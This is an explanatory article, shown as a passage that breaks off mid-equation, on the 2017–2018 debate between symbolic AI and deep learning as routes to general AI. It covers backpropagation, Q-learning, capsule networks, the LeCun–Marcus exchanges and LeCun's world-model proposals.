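# Symbols, explicit models and learned representations as routes to general AI: the debate of 2017–2018 and its later course

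## The terms of the dispute: symbols, models and learned representations

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how to build it. One tradition writes knowledge down as symbols and reasons over them with explicit rules. The other trains artificial neural networks by adjusting large sets of numbers until the networks' outputs fit the data. The dispute reached a wider public in 2017 and 2018, when leading figures in deep learning, the modern form of the neural-network tradition, acknowledged some of its limits and critics proposed other routes.

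In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2018 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe a logic-inspired tradition, in which intelligence is fundamentally step-by-step reasoning, and a brain-inspired tradition, in which it is fundamentally learning representations from data. A representation is the internal form in which a system stores information about its input or the world. Both traditions use representations, but they differ in where these come from and what a system does with them.

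### Rules over symbols

Symbol manipulation means computing by applying explicit rules to discrete symbols and variables, as logic, algebra and ordinary program code do. One such rule is that for any x, y and z, if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z. The letters are variables, which any name can fill. Given the facts that Ada is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cy, a program matches x to Ada, y to Ben and z to Cy, and adds the fact that Ada is a grandparent of Cy. The program can apply the same rule to names it has not processed before.

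In a review of deep learning in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that the only thing that matters about a symbol is whether it is the same as some other symbol. The rule applies to every family because it does not depend on anything inside the symbol "Ada". For the same reason, somebody has to supply the facts in symbolic form, and a photograph of Ada with her grandchildren is not in that form.

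### Networks and training

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum z through a simple function, often max(0, z). For a picture, the bottom layer might receive the brightness of each pixel, and the top layer might output scores for labels such as "cat" and "car". Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are too.

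Training changes the weights to reduce a measured error. Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5. An input of 2 gives an output of 1, but the right answer is 3. The error, defined as half the squared difference, is 2. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so raising the weight lowers the error. Raising it by 0.4, one tenth of the slope's size, brings the weight to 0.9, the output to 1.8 and the error down to 0.72. Repeating such steps is called gradient descent. In practice, engineers compute the average slope over a small batch of examples, adjust the weights, and repeat with the next batch until the average error stops falling. They then test the network on examples it has not seen.

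A network of the mid-2010s could have hundreds of millions of weights, and those in the lower layers affect the error only through the layers above. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to find the slope of the error with respect to every weight in one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and works down layer by layer to the input. For each unit, it adds up the slopes of the connected units in the layer above, each multiplied by the connecting weight.

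This was interesting for AI because of the network's "hidden" units, those between input and output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, reported that these units came to stand for important features of the task, although nobody had specified the features. LeCun and colleagues explain that in a network trained on images, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. Engineers had previously designed such features by hand. A network trained to predict the next word of news stories gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, and the vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday come out very similar. Much of what the network learns about one day therefore also applies to the other, without a rule about weekdays. Such features and vectors are called learned representations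 because they come from training on data rather than from a human designer.

### One robot, three methods

The terms "model-free" and "model-based" draw a separate distinction, which a small maze task illustrates. In 1990, Sutton used a maze of 6 by 9 squares, some of them barriers, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. A robot can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 when it enters the goal square and nothing otherwise. After reaching the goal, it starts again.

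A model-free learner gets no map and builds none. It keeps a table with one number, Q(x, a), for each square x and move a, an estimate of the reward that will follow. After a move from x to y that brings reward r, it corrects the entry:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [ r + γ · max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, a) ]

Here max Q(y, ·) is the largest number stored for the new square, β sets the size of the correction, and γ, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. This method is called Q-learning. All entries begin at zero, so the robot wanders at first. When it first reaches the goal, only the last move gains value. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, that move is now worth 1. On a later trip the move before it becomes worth 0.9, and then the one before that becomes worth 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the goal by roughly one step per trip, and Sutton observed the same in a closely related trial-and-error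 learner. Once trained, the robot makes the move with the highest number stored for its square. It does not work out where a move would take it, either during training or afterwards.

A planner instead starts with rules supplied by the designer, who describes the squares, the barriers and the effect of each move. The program gives the goal a cost of 0 and every other square a cost of 1 plus the lowest cost among the squares it can reach in one move, and repeats the calculation until the costs stop changing. The robot then always moves to the reachable square with the lowest cost. This gives it a shortest route before it has moved, and if a barrier shifts, someone edits the description and the program recalculates. Such a program is a solver, which computes the answer from an explicit description of a problem, without training.

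The remaining method starts without a map and makes one. The robot tries moves, records where each leads, and runs the planner's calculation on those records. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) compared this method with Q-learning on grid problems in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. On a representative problem, exploring and then planning was about 135 times as fast as the quickest version of Q-learning and took about 23 times fewer actions, and that version of Q-learning never found the right value for every square. Exploring and then planning was about 250 times as fast as the quickest version that reliably found them all. The conditions favored planning because each move always had the same effect, so the robot needed to try it only once. Georgiev and colleagues call their method "model-free" because the robot is not given a model. The more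 usual label is "model-based". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes model-based planning as learning an approximate model from data and then planning with it.

Sutton's Dyna systems mixed the two activities. When the robot made 100 imagined moves in its learned model for each real one, it was generally following the best path by its fourth trip. But a learned model did not guarantee that a system would adapt to change. When Sutton blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the Dyna systems built on Q-learning found the detour after about 800 steps, while another Dyna system, which also had a learned model, received almost no further reward.

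A model-based system chooses actions by reasoning or planning with a model, which may be "known or learned", according to the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The model need not be symbolic. The robot's model could be a neural network that predicts the next camera image from the present one and a move. Such a network is a world model, a representation that predicts how a situation will change, and it may contain only learned numbers. A symbolic system can also lack a model. For example, a handwritten list of reactions such as "if there is a wall on the right, go up" is symbolic but predicts nothing. People often confuse the two distinctions because the best-known examples pair them. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, contrasts model-free learners with model-based solvers, but counts learning models among the open problems.

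Learning an accurate model is hard outside toy mazes. Planners chain many predictions together, and *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) warns that errors accumulate quickly along the chain. The maze's designer also gave all three methods numbered squares to start from. A robot with a camera would first have to work out from pixels that positions and walls exist, and Geffner notes that the standard methods for learning models assume somebody has already done this.

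### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments about whether AI "needs symbols" usually involve one of three claims, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence about another.

The replacement claim is that symbols or explicit models are enough for general AI, including perception, without learned representations. The addition claim is that learned representations are necessary but not enough, and that people must add symbol manipulation, explicit models or search procedures to them. A system that combines neural networks with symbol manipulation is called neurosymbolic, or hybrid. The learning claim is that a system can learn everything it needs, including rules and planning if it needs them.

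Much of the confusion is between the addition claim and the learning claim. Suppose a network trained only on examples came to apply algebraic rules without fail. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of hybrids, would still call it a hybrid. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, written in 2022, he separates how a developed system works from how it came to work that way, and says that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". A supporter of the learning claim would, with good reason, count the same network as a victory, because it would suggest that symbol manipulation is useful and that nobody has to build it in. A network that could not acquire the rules even with adequate training would favour the addition claim, and Marcus provisionally judged the deep learning of 2022 to be in this position.

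Nobody in the dispute thinks a system can learn without built-in structure, meaning the algorithms, formats or knowledge that designers put into it before it learns. It needs at least a learning procedure. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, have much more built in. They apply the same weights at every position in a picture, because their designers knew that a pattern can appear anywhere. The participants disagree about how much structure to build in, and what kind.

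Whether a system is a hybrid also depends on what is counted as part of it. A language model is a network trained to predict text, and today it often runs inside a harness, which is ordinary program code that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its work. Although the network alone may be a product of learning, the network and harness together are a hybrid on Marcus's definition.

### Why "general AI" has no agreed test

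All three claims are about reaching general AI, and there is no accepted way to tell when a system has reached it. The term "human-level" does not specify which humans or which tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ widely in schooling, culture and access to tools, and that the comparison has no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way of combining scores and no fixed resource budget. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The same paper recalls the 2023 argument over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The parties largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that qualified as general intelligence. Commercial interest complicates the matter further, since many definitions come from the companies that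 build the models, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a numerical score for general intelligence. It takes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard, divides cognition into ten domains and adapts human psychological tests to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory a severe weakness. Having an explicit scale is an improvement, but anyone who would choose other domains or weights can reject the total. Narrower abilities are easier to test. One that recurs throughout the dispute is systematic generalisation, which means applying a known rule correctly to new combinations of known parts.

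### The dispute before 2017

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had worked on AI programs since the 1950s, gave the symbolic tradition its central thesis in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. "Sufficient" meant that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to show intelligence of human scope, and "necessary" meant that anything generally intelligent, including a person, would prove on analysis to be such a system. They added that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating, modifying and testing candidate solutions, and that intelligence lies in choosing well what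 to try next.

Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. As evidence for sufficiency, they cited twenty years of programs, including chess programs that had progressed from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. For necessity, they cited symbolic models of how people solve problems and the absence of any rival theory specific enough to run as a program, an argument that could hold only until such a rival appeared. The sufficiency half of the hypothesis is close to the replacement claim, though it does not rule out a symbol system that learns.

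Handwritten knowledge struggled at scale. According to Geffner, programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail in situations their programmers had not foreseen. Some researchers responded by narrowing the domain until a person could write down everything relevant, which produced expert systems. Others tried to write down all of common sense, the aim of Douglas Lenat's Cyc project. By the 1980s the field had reached an impasse, and research shifted towards learners and solvers, which are general algorithms for mathematically well-defined tasks. Geffner, who works on solvers, explains why researchers turned away from handwritten knowledge, but he gives no measurements of Cyc that would show how far that project could have gone.

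Backpropagation revived neural networks in the same decade, under the name connectionism, and drew an objection that still shapes the debate. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody can understand "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. A traveller who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but no speaker of the language does. They explained systematicity by arguing that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Suppose instead that a network stores the first thought as a set of active features, including "John-as-lover" and "girl-as-loved". The second thought needs "girl-as-lover" and "John-as-loved", which are different features, and nothing in the design explains why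 a system that has one set should have the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could be wired up to manipulate symbols, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had recognised in 1943. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network would only be the hardware, and that the symbolic account would still be the right one at the level of thought. Connectionists would then either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by building a symbol system. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the charge rested on a false premise, since researchers had already built networks with structured representations. Several more such networks followed, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they met the challenge, and philosophers and psychologists were still debating it in *The architecture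 of cognition* (2014). The challenge was aimed at a theory of the human mind, but an engineer can ignore that question and still test whether a trained network that handles one arrangement of familiar parts also handles the others.

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about a million labelled images. A deep convolutional network almost halved the error rate of the best competing approaches. Bengio and colleagues credit this result to the huge labelled collection that Fei-Fei Li and collaborators had assembled and to Alex Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics processors. They recall that computer-vision researchers then rapidly dropped hand-engineered methods. The network's success was strong evidence that learned features beat hand-designed ones at recognising objects, but the competition did not test reasoning. Marcus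 objected the same year that deep learning had no way to represent causal relationships and no obvious way to perform logical inference.

In 2015, LeCun and colleagues argued that machine translation raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions. Networks had become competitive at the task by turning a whole sentence into a vector and generating the French translation from it. LeCun and colleagues called for new paradigms to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". They also expected major progress to come from systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning, though nobody had yet shown that a network could learn such reasoning as well as it had learned to see.

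## What researchers conceded about deep learning in 2017 and 2018

In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wanted to replace rules and symbols with operations on vectors. By the end of 2018 all three had publicly criticized deep learning, and its critics were quoting them. Their admissions were narrower than the quotations suggest. They concerned backpropagation, training on labelled examples and the network designs of the day, and the three men expected better learning to fix these problems. Nearly all the critics wanted to keep deep learning and add to it.

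### Hinton's remark about starting again

At a conference in Toronto on 13 September 2017, Hinton told Steve LeVine of the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the method he had helped make famous in 1986. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduces the opening of LeVine's article, in which Hinton says, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Other scientists at the conference said backpropagation still had a core role.

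In *What Neural Nets Really Are*, the statistician William Briggs quoted a longer extract that gives Hinton's reason. Hinton wanted networks to become intelligent on their own through unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. "I suspect that means getting rid of back-propagation," he said.

Hinton gave a different account when Ford (2018) interviewed him for the book *Architects of Intelligence*. He said Axios had not properly reported the context. He said he had been talking about the brain, which may not use backpropagation, and that whatever it uses instead would be an interesting candidate for machines. He "didn't at all mean that we should throw out backpropagation", which he called the mainstay of all the deep learning that works. This does not quite fit his remark about unsupervised learning, which concerned machines, so he may have softened his position. He did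 not turn to symbols in either account. He told Ford that the basic premise of conventional AI was "just wrong" because, although symbols may go into a mind and come out of it, there are big vectors of neural activity in between.

Later that September, James Somers profiled Hinton for MIT Technology Review in *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). Somers, not Hinton, suggests that researchers may have got nearly all they could from backpropagation and that progress might level off. Hinton complains that most conference papers present minor variations on existing methods, when researchers should be asking what those methods do poorly.

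### Capsules, Hinton's proposed repair

Hinton was working on a new design for vision, which he called capsules. He told Somers that the idea "just has to be right", although it had not yet improved his networks much. In October he and two colleagues at Google published a working version in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which set out both the complaint and the remedy.

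The complaint was that the design of a convolutional network lets it cope with an object that has moved, but not with one that has turned or stretched. Designers can add copies of each feature detector or collect more labelled pictures, but the number they need grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can change. If each property has ten settings, covering one property takes ten detectors and covering every combination of four takes 10,000.

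A capsule is a small group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain thing is present, such as a loop or a whole digit. Its direction represents the thing's properties, such as position, size and slant. To keep the length below 1, the program takes the capsule's total input s and computes

v = ( |s|² / (1 + |s|²) ) · ( s / |s| )

An input of length 3 gives an output of length 0.9, and an input of length 0.1 gives one of about 0.01.

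The program then has to work out which larger object each capsule's part belongs to. Suppose one capsule has detected a loop and another a straight stroke. For each candidate digit, each capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the digit's size and slant. If the digit is a 9, the two predictions for a 9 agree, while those for a 6 conflict. At first each capsule divides its output equally among the candidates. The program adds up the predictions for each candidate, measures how well each capsule's prediction agrees with the total, and shifts that capsule's output towards the candidates where agreement is high. The shares are proportional to e raised to the accumulated agreement, so an agreement of 1 for the 9 and 0 for the 6 moves the shares from 50:50 to about 73:27. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds of this. The same matrix works from any viewpoint because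 the loop of a 9 stays in the same place relative to the rest of the digit however the digit is turned.

On single handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many weights. On pairs of digits printed almost on top of each other, its error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1%. In the test most relevant to viewpoint, networks trained on digits that had only been moved had to classify digits that had been slightly rotated, stretched or skewed. A capsule network scored 79% and a network without capsules scored 66%, though both scored about 99.2% on ordinary digits. These are small grey images on plain backgrounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues partly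 blamed the varied backgrounds, and wrote that capsules probably needed many more small insights before they could beat a highly developed technology.

With capsules, Hinton changed the design of neural networks but still trained them by gradient descent, a month after he had spoken of throwing backpropagation away. The designers built in the vector format, the routing procedure and an assumption that each location holds at most one object of a given type, which is more built-in structure than an ordinary convolutional network has. The network learned the rest through training. The University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI* reports that, at a technology conference in Toronto, he said of existing networks, "We just sort of made them up." His later proposal, GLOM, described in Communications of the ACM's *GLOM*, was also a neural network.

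### LeCun and Marcus at New York University

On 5 October 2017, LeCun and Marcus debated whether AI needs more innate machinery, with the philosopher David Chalmers moderating. Marcus opened with a list of points on which the two agreed. He recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that he had sent LeCun the list that day and that LeCun had accepted it.

Marcus also proposed ten things he thought important for AI, mostly ways of representing information. Marcus (2018) reports in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that when Chalmers asked LeCun about the list, LeCun suggested that none of the ten needed to be innate and offered no others. On this account, LeCun conceded nothing about learning. Marcus praised LeCun's early work on convolution.

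That same month, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio appeared together at a conference in Montreal. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that they agreed deep learning research was "no longer on the fast track". The words are the reporter's, and without a quotation from any of the three, it is hard to know how much they conceded.

### Rahimi's charge of alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that researchers were piling up tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly, and that alchemists had also made useful discoveries. In Somers's article, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto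 similarly compared deep learning to building bridges before physics, when nobody could say why one stood and another fell.

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked, but nobody could prove that training would converge. LeCun granted that the field needed to understand its methods better, and told Rahimi to work on it.

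In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi then narrowed his claim. He wrote that the problem was "one of pedagogy" and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experts knew intuitively. He agreed that alchemical methods were important. So the dispute had little to do with what deep learning could achieve, though people often count it among the setbacks for deep learning in that period. Neither he nor LeCun mentioned symbols or suggested replacing trained networks.

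### Marcus's appraisal and the replies

On 2 January 2018 Marcus posted *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), a paper that listed ten limits of deep learning, beginning with its need for large amounts of data. The paper opens with two quotations. The first is Hinton's Axios line about funerals and suspicious graduate students, in which he was quoting Max Planck. In the second, François Chollet of Google, author of the Keras software library, describes "diminishing returns" in vision and speech. Marcus wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall, as Hinton and Chollet had begun to imply.

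This is a stretch in Hinton's case. Marcus cites the capsules paper and reports that convolutional networks may face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". Sabour and colleagues had asked whether there were any such inefficiencies, and named difficulty with new viewpoints as a good candidate. They had doubts about convolutional networks specifically and proposed a different kind of neural network.

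Marcus wrote that deep learning was unlikely to disappear, "nor should it", and that other techniques must supplement it. The replies came within days and were mostly hostile. Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, called the paper disappointing in ten tweets. He objected that deep learning learns representations, not only mappings from inputs to outputs, and that its translation systems worked better than anything the symbolic tradition had produced. LeCun endorsed Dietterich's criticism and later dismissed Marcus's paper as "mostly wrong". According to Synced, when LeCun was asked how many of Marcus's recommendations were valuable, he answered "exactly zero".

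LeCun also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which means training on examples labelled with the right answers. The suggestion has some basis, because Marcus defines deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, and leaves its other uses to a footnote. Several of his criticisms therefore apply to training on labelled data, which LeCun was happy to see criticized. But Marcus knew the difference, and one of his recommendations was more work on unsupervised learning. LeCun wanted that too, so "exactly zero" is hard to take literally.

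On 5 January LeCun wrote on Facebook: "Deep Learning est mort. Vive Differentiable Programming!" He was proposing a new name for deep learning, not conceding that it had failed. A program is differentiable if one can compute how a small change in any of its weights would change its output, which allows gradient descent to train the whole program. LeCun said people had begun to assemble such programs from many kinds of trainable blocks, sometimes with loops and conditions that depended on the input. Dietterich had used the term "differentiable programming" a day or so earlier.

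The new name did reflect, perhaps unintentionally, how much of a network a programmer writes. The programmer chooses the blocks and loops, and training supplies the numbers. Marcus noticed this too. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he said that some work in differentiable programming came close to manipulating symbols, and that he was cautiously optimistic about it.

### Structure as a necessary good or a necessary evil

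LeCun made his clearest concession in a discussion with Christopher Manning at Stanford on 2 February 2018. Manning, a linguist and computer scientist, had taken up deep learning but wanted to put more of the structure of language into it. Abigail See (2018), who moderated, recorded that Manning called structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil".

Manning argued that structure lets a system learn more from less data, and at a higher level of abstraction. Language is recursive, with phrases inside phrases, so he thought networks for language should be too. He admitted that the results so far were mixed, since networks that followed the tree structure of a sentence did not reliably do better. LeCun replied that every built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be out of date. He guessed that convolutional networks, his own best-known work, might be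 obsolete in ten years.

He also said that the purpose of structure was to make training practical, and that a similar network without it would work just as well but take longer to train. Marcus had written something close to this a month before: with infinite data and infinite computing power, there might be little need for any technique besides deep learning. Both men accepted that structure reduces the data and computation needed. They disagreed about how large the reduction is, and whether it matters once computers are faster and learning methods better. Experiments can settle a disagreement about quantities like these, though neither man gave a number.

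LeCun and Manning agreed that the methods of 2018 did many things badly, including memory, planning, world knowledge and reasoning in several steps. LeCun accepted that deep learning lacked basic principles. Manning went further, saying that reliance on huge amounts of data and computing power had "perverted the field" of computational linguistics, because researchers could succeed with systems that merely matched new cases to similar old ones. Both looked to unsupervised learning for a solution, but Manning thought that the right structure would make it possible, while LeCun thought that it would make most of the structure unnecessary. LeCun argued that the brain has no built-in convolution but still learns the same edge detectors.

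### Reinforcement learning, and talk of a winter

Twelve days after the Stanford discussion, Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, criticized his own field in an essay titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Deep reinforcement learning, one of deep learning's most celebrated branches, works by trial and error like the Q-learning robot in the maze, but trains a network instead of using a table. Irpan's best-known figure is that Rainbow, then one of the strongest systems, needed about 18 million frames of an Atari video game to reach typical human performance. At 60 frames a second, that is 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up within minutes.

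The comparison slightly favours people, since a person comes to the game after years of watching things move and collide, while the network starts from arbitrary weights. It is still a fair measure of how much practice the method needed. Irpan saw learned models of the environment as one way to reduce that practice. He described himself as pessimistic in the short term and optimistic in the long term, and he meant the "yet" in his title. LeCun had also criticised deep reinforcement learning, and Marcus thought he was right to do so.

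Others expected the field to lose funding and goodwill. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision, published a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*. It predicted another "winter", a slump in funding and interest like those that followed earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI, and cited the troubles of self-driving cars as a sign of it. The slump did not come. Hinton gave a reason not to expect one in his interview with Ford. In the 1980s people had hoped for great things from backpropagation and had not got them, but by 2018 it had already done great things, so he argued that it could not all be hype. In any case, a forecast about investors is weak evidence about methods, because a sound idea can lose funding, as LeCun had reminded Rahimi, and a limited one can attract it.

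### The exchange of November 2018

In November, Bengio told MIT Technology Review that the field should face the hard problems of AI rather than settle for incremental advances. He said deep learning had to be extended to reasoning, learning about causes, and exploring the world for information. "I'm not saying I want to forget deep learning," he added, explaining that he wanted to build on it.

Marcus posted the interview on Twitter as a welcome change of view, since one of deep learning's founders now seemed to share his doubts of 2012. LeCun answered sharply, and the quarrel lasted more than a week, drawing in Dietterich and others. By Marcus's account, LeCun accused him of hating deep learning and said that people who do not develop algorithms had no right to criticise it. Marcus replied that he had used deep learning in his company and would be crazy to ignore it. He said he hated the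 notion that it might reach general intelligence by itself, given a little more time and data.

LeCun and Marcus were close on the substance. In a tweet of 26 November, quoted by The Next Web (2018), LeCun wrote that since deep learning existed and general AI did not, "we are missing something", and that the interesting question was what. He added that deep learning "will be part of the solution". Marcus could have agreed with all of this. But LeCun defined deep learning as any gradient-based learning of non-linear functions, which would include almost any hybrid with a trainable part, so his statement did not commit him to Marcus's view that symbols were the missing ingredient. In an argument about programs that play the game StarCraft, LeCun also remarked that Facebook's own was "largely rule based". This showed that he was willing to use rules in a product, but not whether he thought general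 AI would need them.

BigML's *Deep learning part 1 not as deep as you think* (2019) describes LeCun and Marcus as often talking past each other, and says LeCun seemed basically to agree with Marcus "in a way that's unsatisfying for Marcus".

### Who wanted to replace what

Critics in 2017 and 2018 generally did not want to discard deep learning, but there was at least one exception. The company Vicarious had proposed schema networks as an alternative. These learned rules of cause and effect in the Atari game Breakout and coped with changes to the game that defeated a leading deep-learning system. Schema networks were still a form of learning, however, and Marcus noted that they apparently could not learn many different games. Judea Pearl, the pioneer of causal reasoning, came from outside deep learning and made a stronger claim than Marcus. He said that human-level AI could not emerge from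 learning machines without a model of causes, which learning cannot supply by itself.

Deep learning's advocates called for replacement more often than its critics did. The pioneers' 2015 article was one example. Marcus also recalled a Stanford lecture from that year in which Hinton compared reasoning with formal symbols to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once wrongly thought light needed to travel through. Hinton still held this view when he spoke to Ford.

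The best evidence of how widely the rest of the field shared this attitude is an email from Dietterich, which Marcus quotes in his paper on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Dietterich thought that most people in machine learning considered symbolic rules "too heavy-handed" as a way to supply prior knowledge. He thought they found such methods very useful for engineering but did not believe that the methods contributed to a plausible theory of general intelligence. This is one person's impression from a private email, not a survey result. But he was well placed to judge, and Ken Forbus, who works in the symbolic tradition, told Marcus that for most AI people the question of innate structure was not even "on the table". Dietterich's distinction also helps explain LeCun's StarCraft remark, since a researcher could write rules for practical systems and still expect general AI to do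 without them.

### Nature against nurture

The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness's announcement of the 2017 debate, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, presented it as a new round of an old dispute between nativists and empiricists. Nativists hold that the mind relies on a great deal of innate machinery for particular domains, such as language, while empiricists hold that it relies mainly on general learning mechanisms. Marcus represented the nativists and LeCun the empiricists.

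The comparison had its uses. It made people say what a system contains before it learns, a subject that the field seldom discussed. Marcus turned it into a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting weights. To show that *a* cannot be zero, Marcus cites a theorem that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, and each generalises in its own way. One can then ask what any program's designers supplied under each letter.

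DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, started "tabula rasa" because it learned without records of human games. Marcus replied that its designers had supplied the rules, the board, convolutional layers and a procedure for searching through possible moves. Both descriptions are accurate, because the program acquired its knowledge of good play by itself but relied on what its designers had built in.

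The framing also made the two camps look further apart than they were. Convolution is plainly innate machinery, as See observed of the Stanford discussion, yet its inventor, LeCun, was representing nurture. Marcus took LeCun's rejection of his ten items to mean that LeCun wanted a, r and k close to zero. But LeCun could reject all ten without rejecting all structure, and four months later he called structure necessary.

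The announcement treated how much to build in and whether to build in symbols as one question, but they have separate answers. Convolution, for example, is built in but is not symbolic, and a network might learn to apply rules to variables without having that ability built in. The announcement's contrast between domain-specific machinery and general mechanisms also leaves no obvious place for operations over variables, which Marcus wanted most. In his scheme these are innate, but they are as useful in algebra as in grammar.

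Marcus cites newborn chicks that appear to recognise faces, and babies who pick up abstract rules from two minutes of artificial speech. These findings are good evidence that evolution equips animals with a lot before they learn, but weaker evidence about what machines need, because evolution also had to find that equipment, over a very long series of trials. A network trained on enough data might learn what animals get from evolution and childhood together. LeCun and Marcus disagreed about whether it could do so with a practical amount of data and computation, and the findings about chicks and babies cannot settle that.

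The nature-versus-nurture framing hid, above all, the difference between a model that a person writes and one that a system learns. LeCun, on the side of nurture, also wanted machines to have models of the world, although the framing associates such models with nature. At Stanford, he and Manning agreed that people constantly build an internal model of the world and revise it as they observe more. LeCun wanted machines to do the same by predicting "everything from everything", without labels or a set task. On the need for a model, he was closer to Pearl than to the model-free approach to game playing in his own field, but he and Pearl disagreed over whether people should write the model or the machine should learn it.

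## The view that machines should learn their own model of the world

In a lecture on 20 November 2017, about six weeks after debating Marcus, LeCun described how a machine might acquire the model of the world that both he and Pearl thought it needed. Vodrahalli (2017) kept a record of the lecture in *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*. LeCun wanted machines to learn by predicting what they would observe next, and then to plan with what they had learned. He still holds this view, but he has changed his mind about what a machine should predict.

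### Why prediction

LeCun's first argument was that a machine gets more feedback from predicting what it will observe than from labels or rewards. A person who labels a photograph gives the machine one item from a list. A program that learns a game by trial and error gets even less, only a signal of whether it did well. A machine that predicts the next moment of a video can check its whole prediction against what happens, without anyone having to label the video.

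A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits of information, and a win or a loss carries at most one. A small video frame, 256 pixels square with 24 bits of colour per pixel, takes up about 1.6 million bits. Much of this is useless for learning, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other and some of the rest is unpredictable noise. LeCun's argument therefore depends on the useful part also being large, which these figures cannot show.

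LeCun's second argument was that model-free learning takes so many trials that it suits games but not driving, where a bad trial can kill someone. An agent with a model can try actions internally ("in your head", as he put it) and faster than real time. He credited the idea to Sutton's Dyna. Engineers had long planned spacecraft trajectories in a similar way, using equations of motion they wrote by hand. But LeCun argued that nobody can write the equations in advance for every room a robot might enter, so the robot has to learn its model by observation.

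A questioner asked whether such models could improve reinforcement learning. LeCun replied that planning with an inaccurate model leaves some error that cannot be removed, and that people had "not figured this out yet".

### Why predicted video is blurred

The obvious way to train a predictor is to have it output the next frame and to penalise the squared difference from the real one. LeCun explained why this gives fuzzy pictures. Suppose a pen is balanced on its tip and is equally likely to fall to the left, at position −1, or to the right, at position +1. If the network guesses position c, its average squared error is

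½(c − 1)² + ½(c + 1)² = c² + 1

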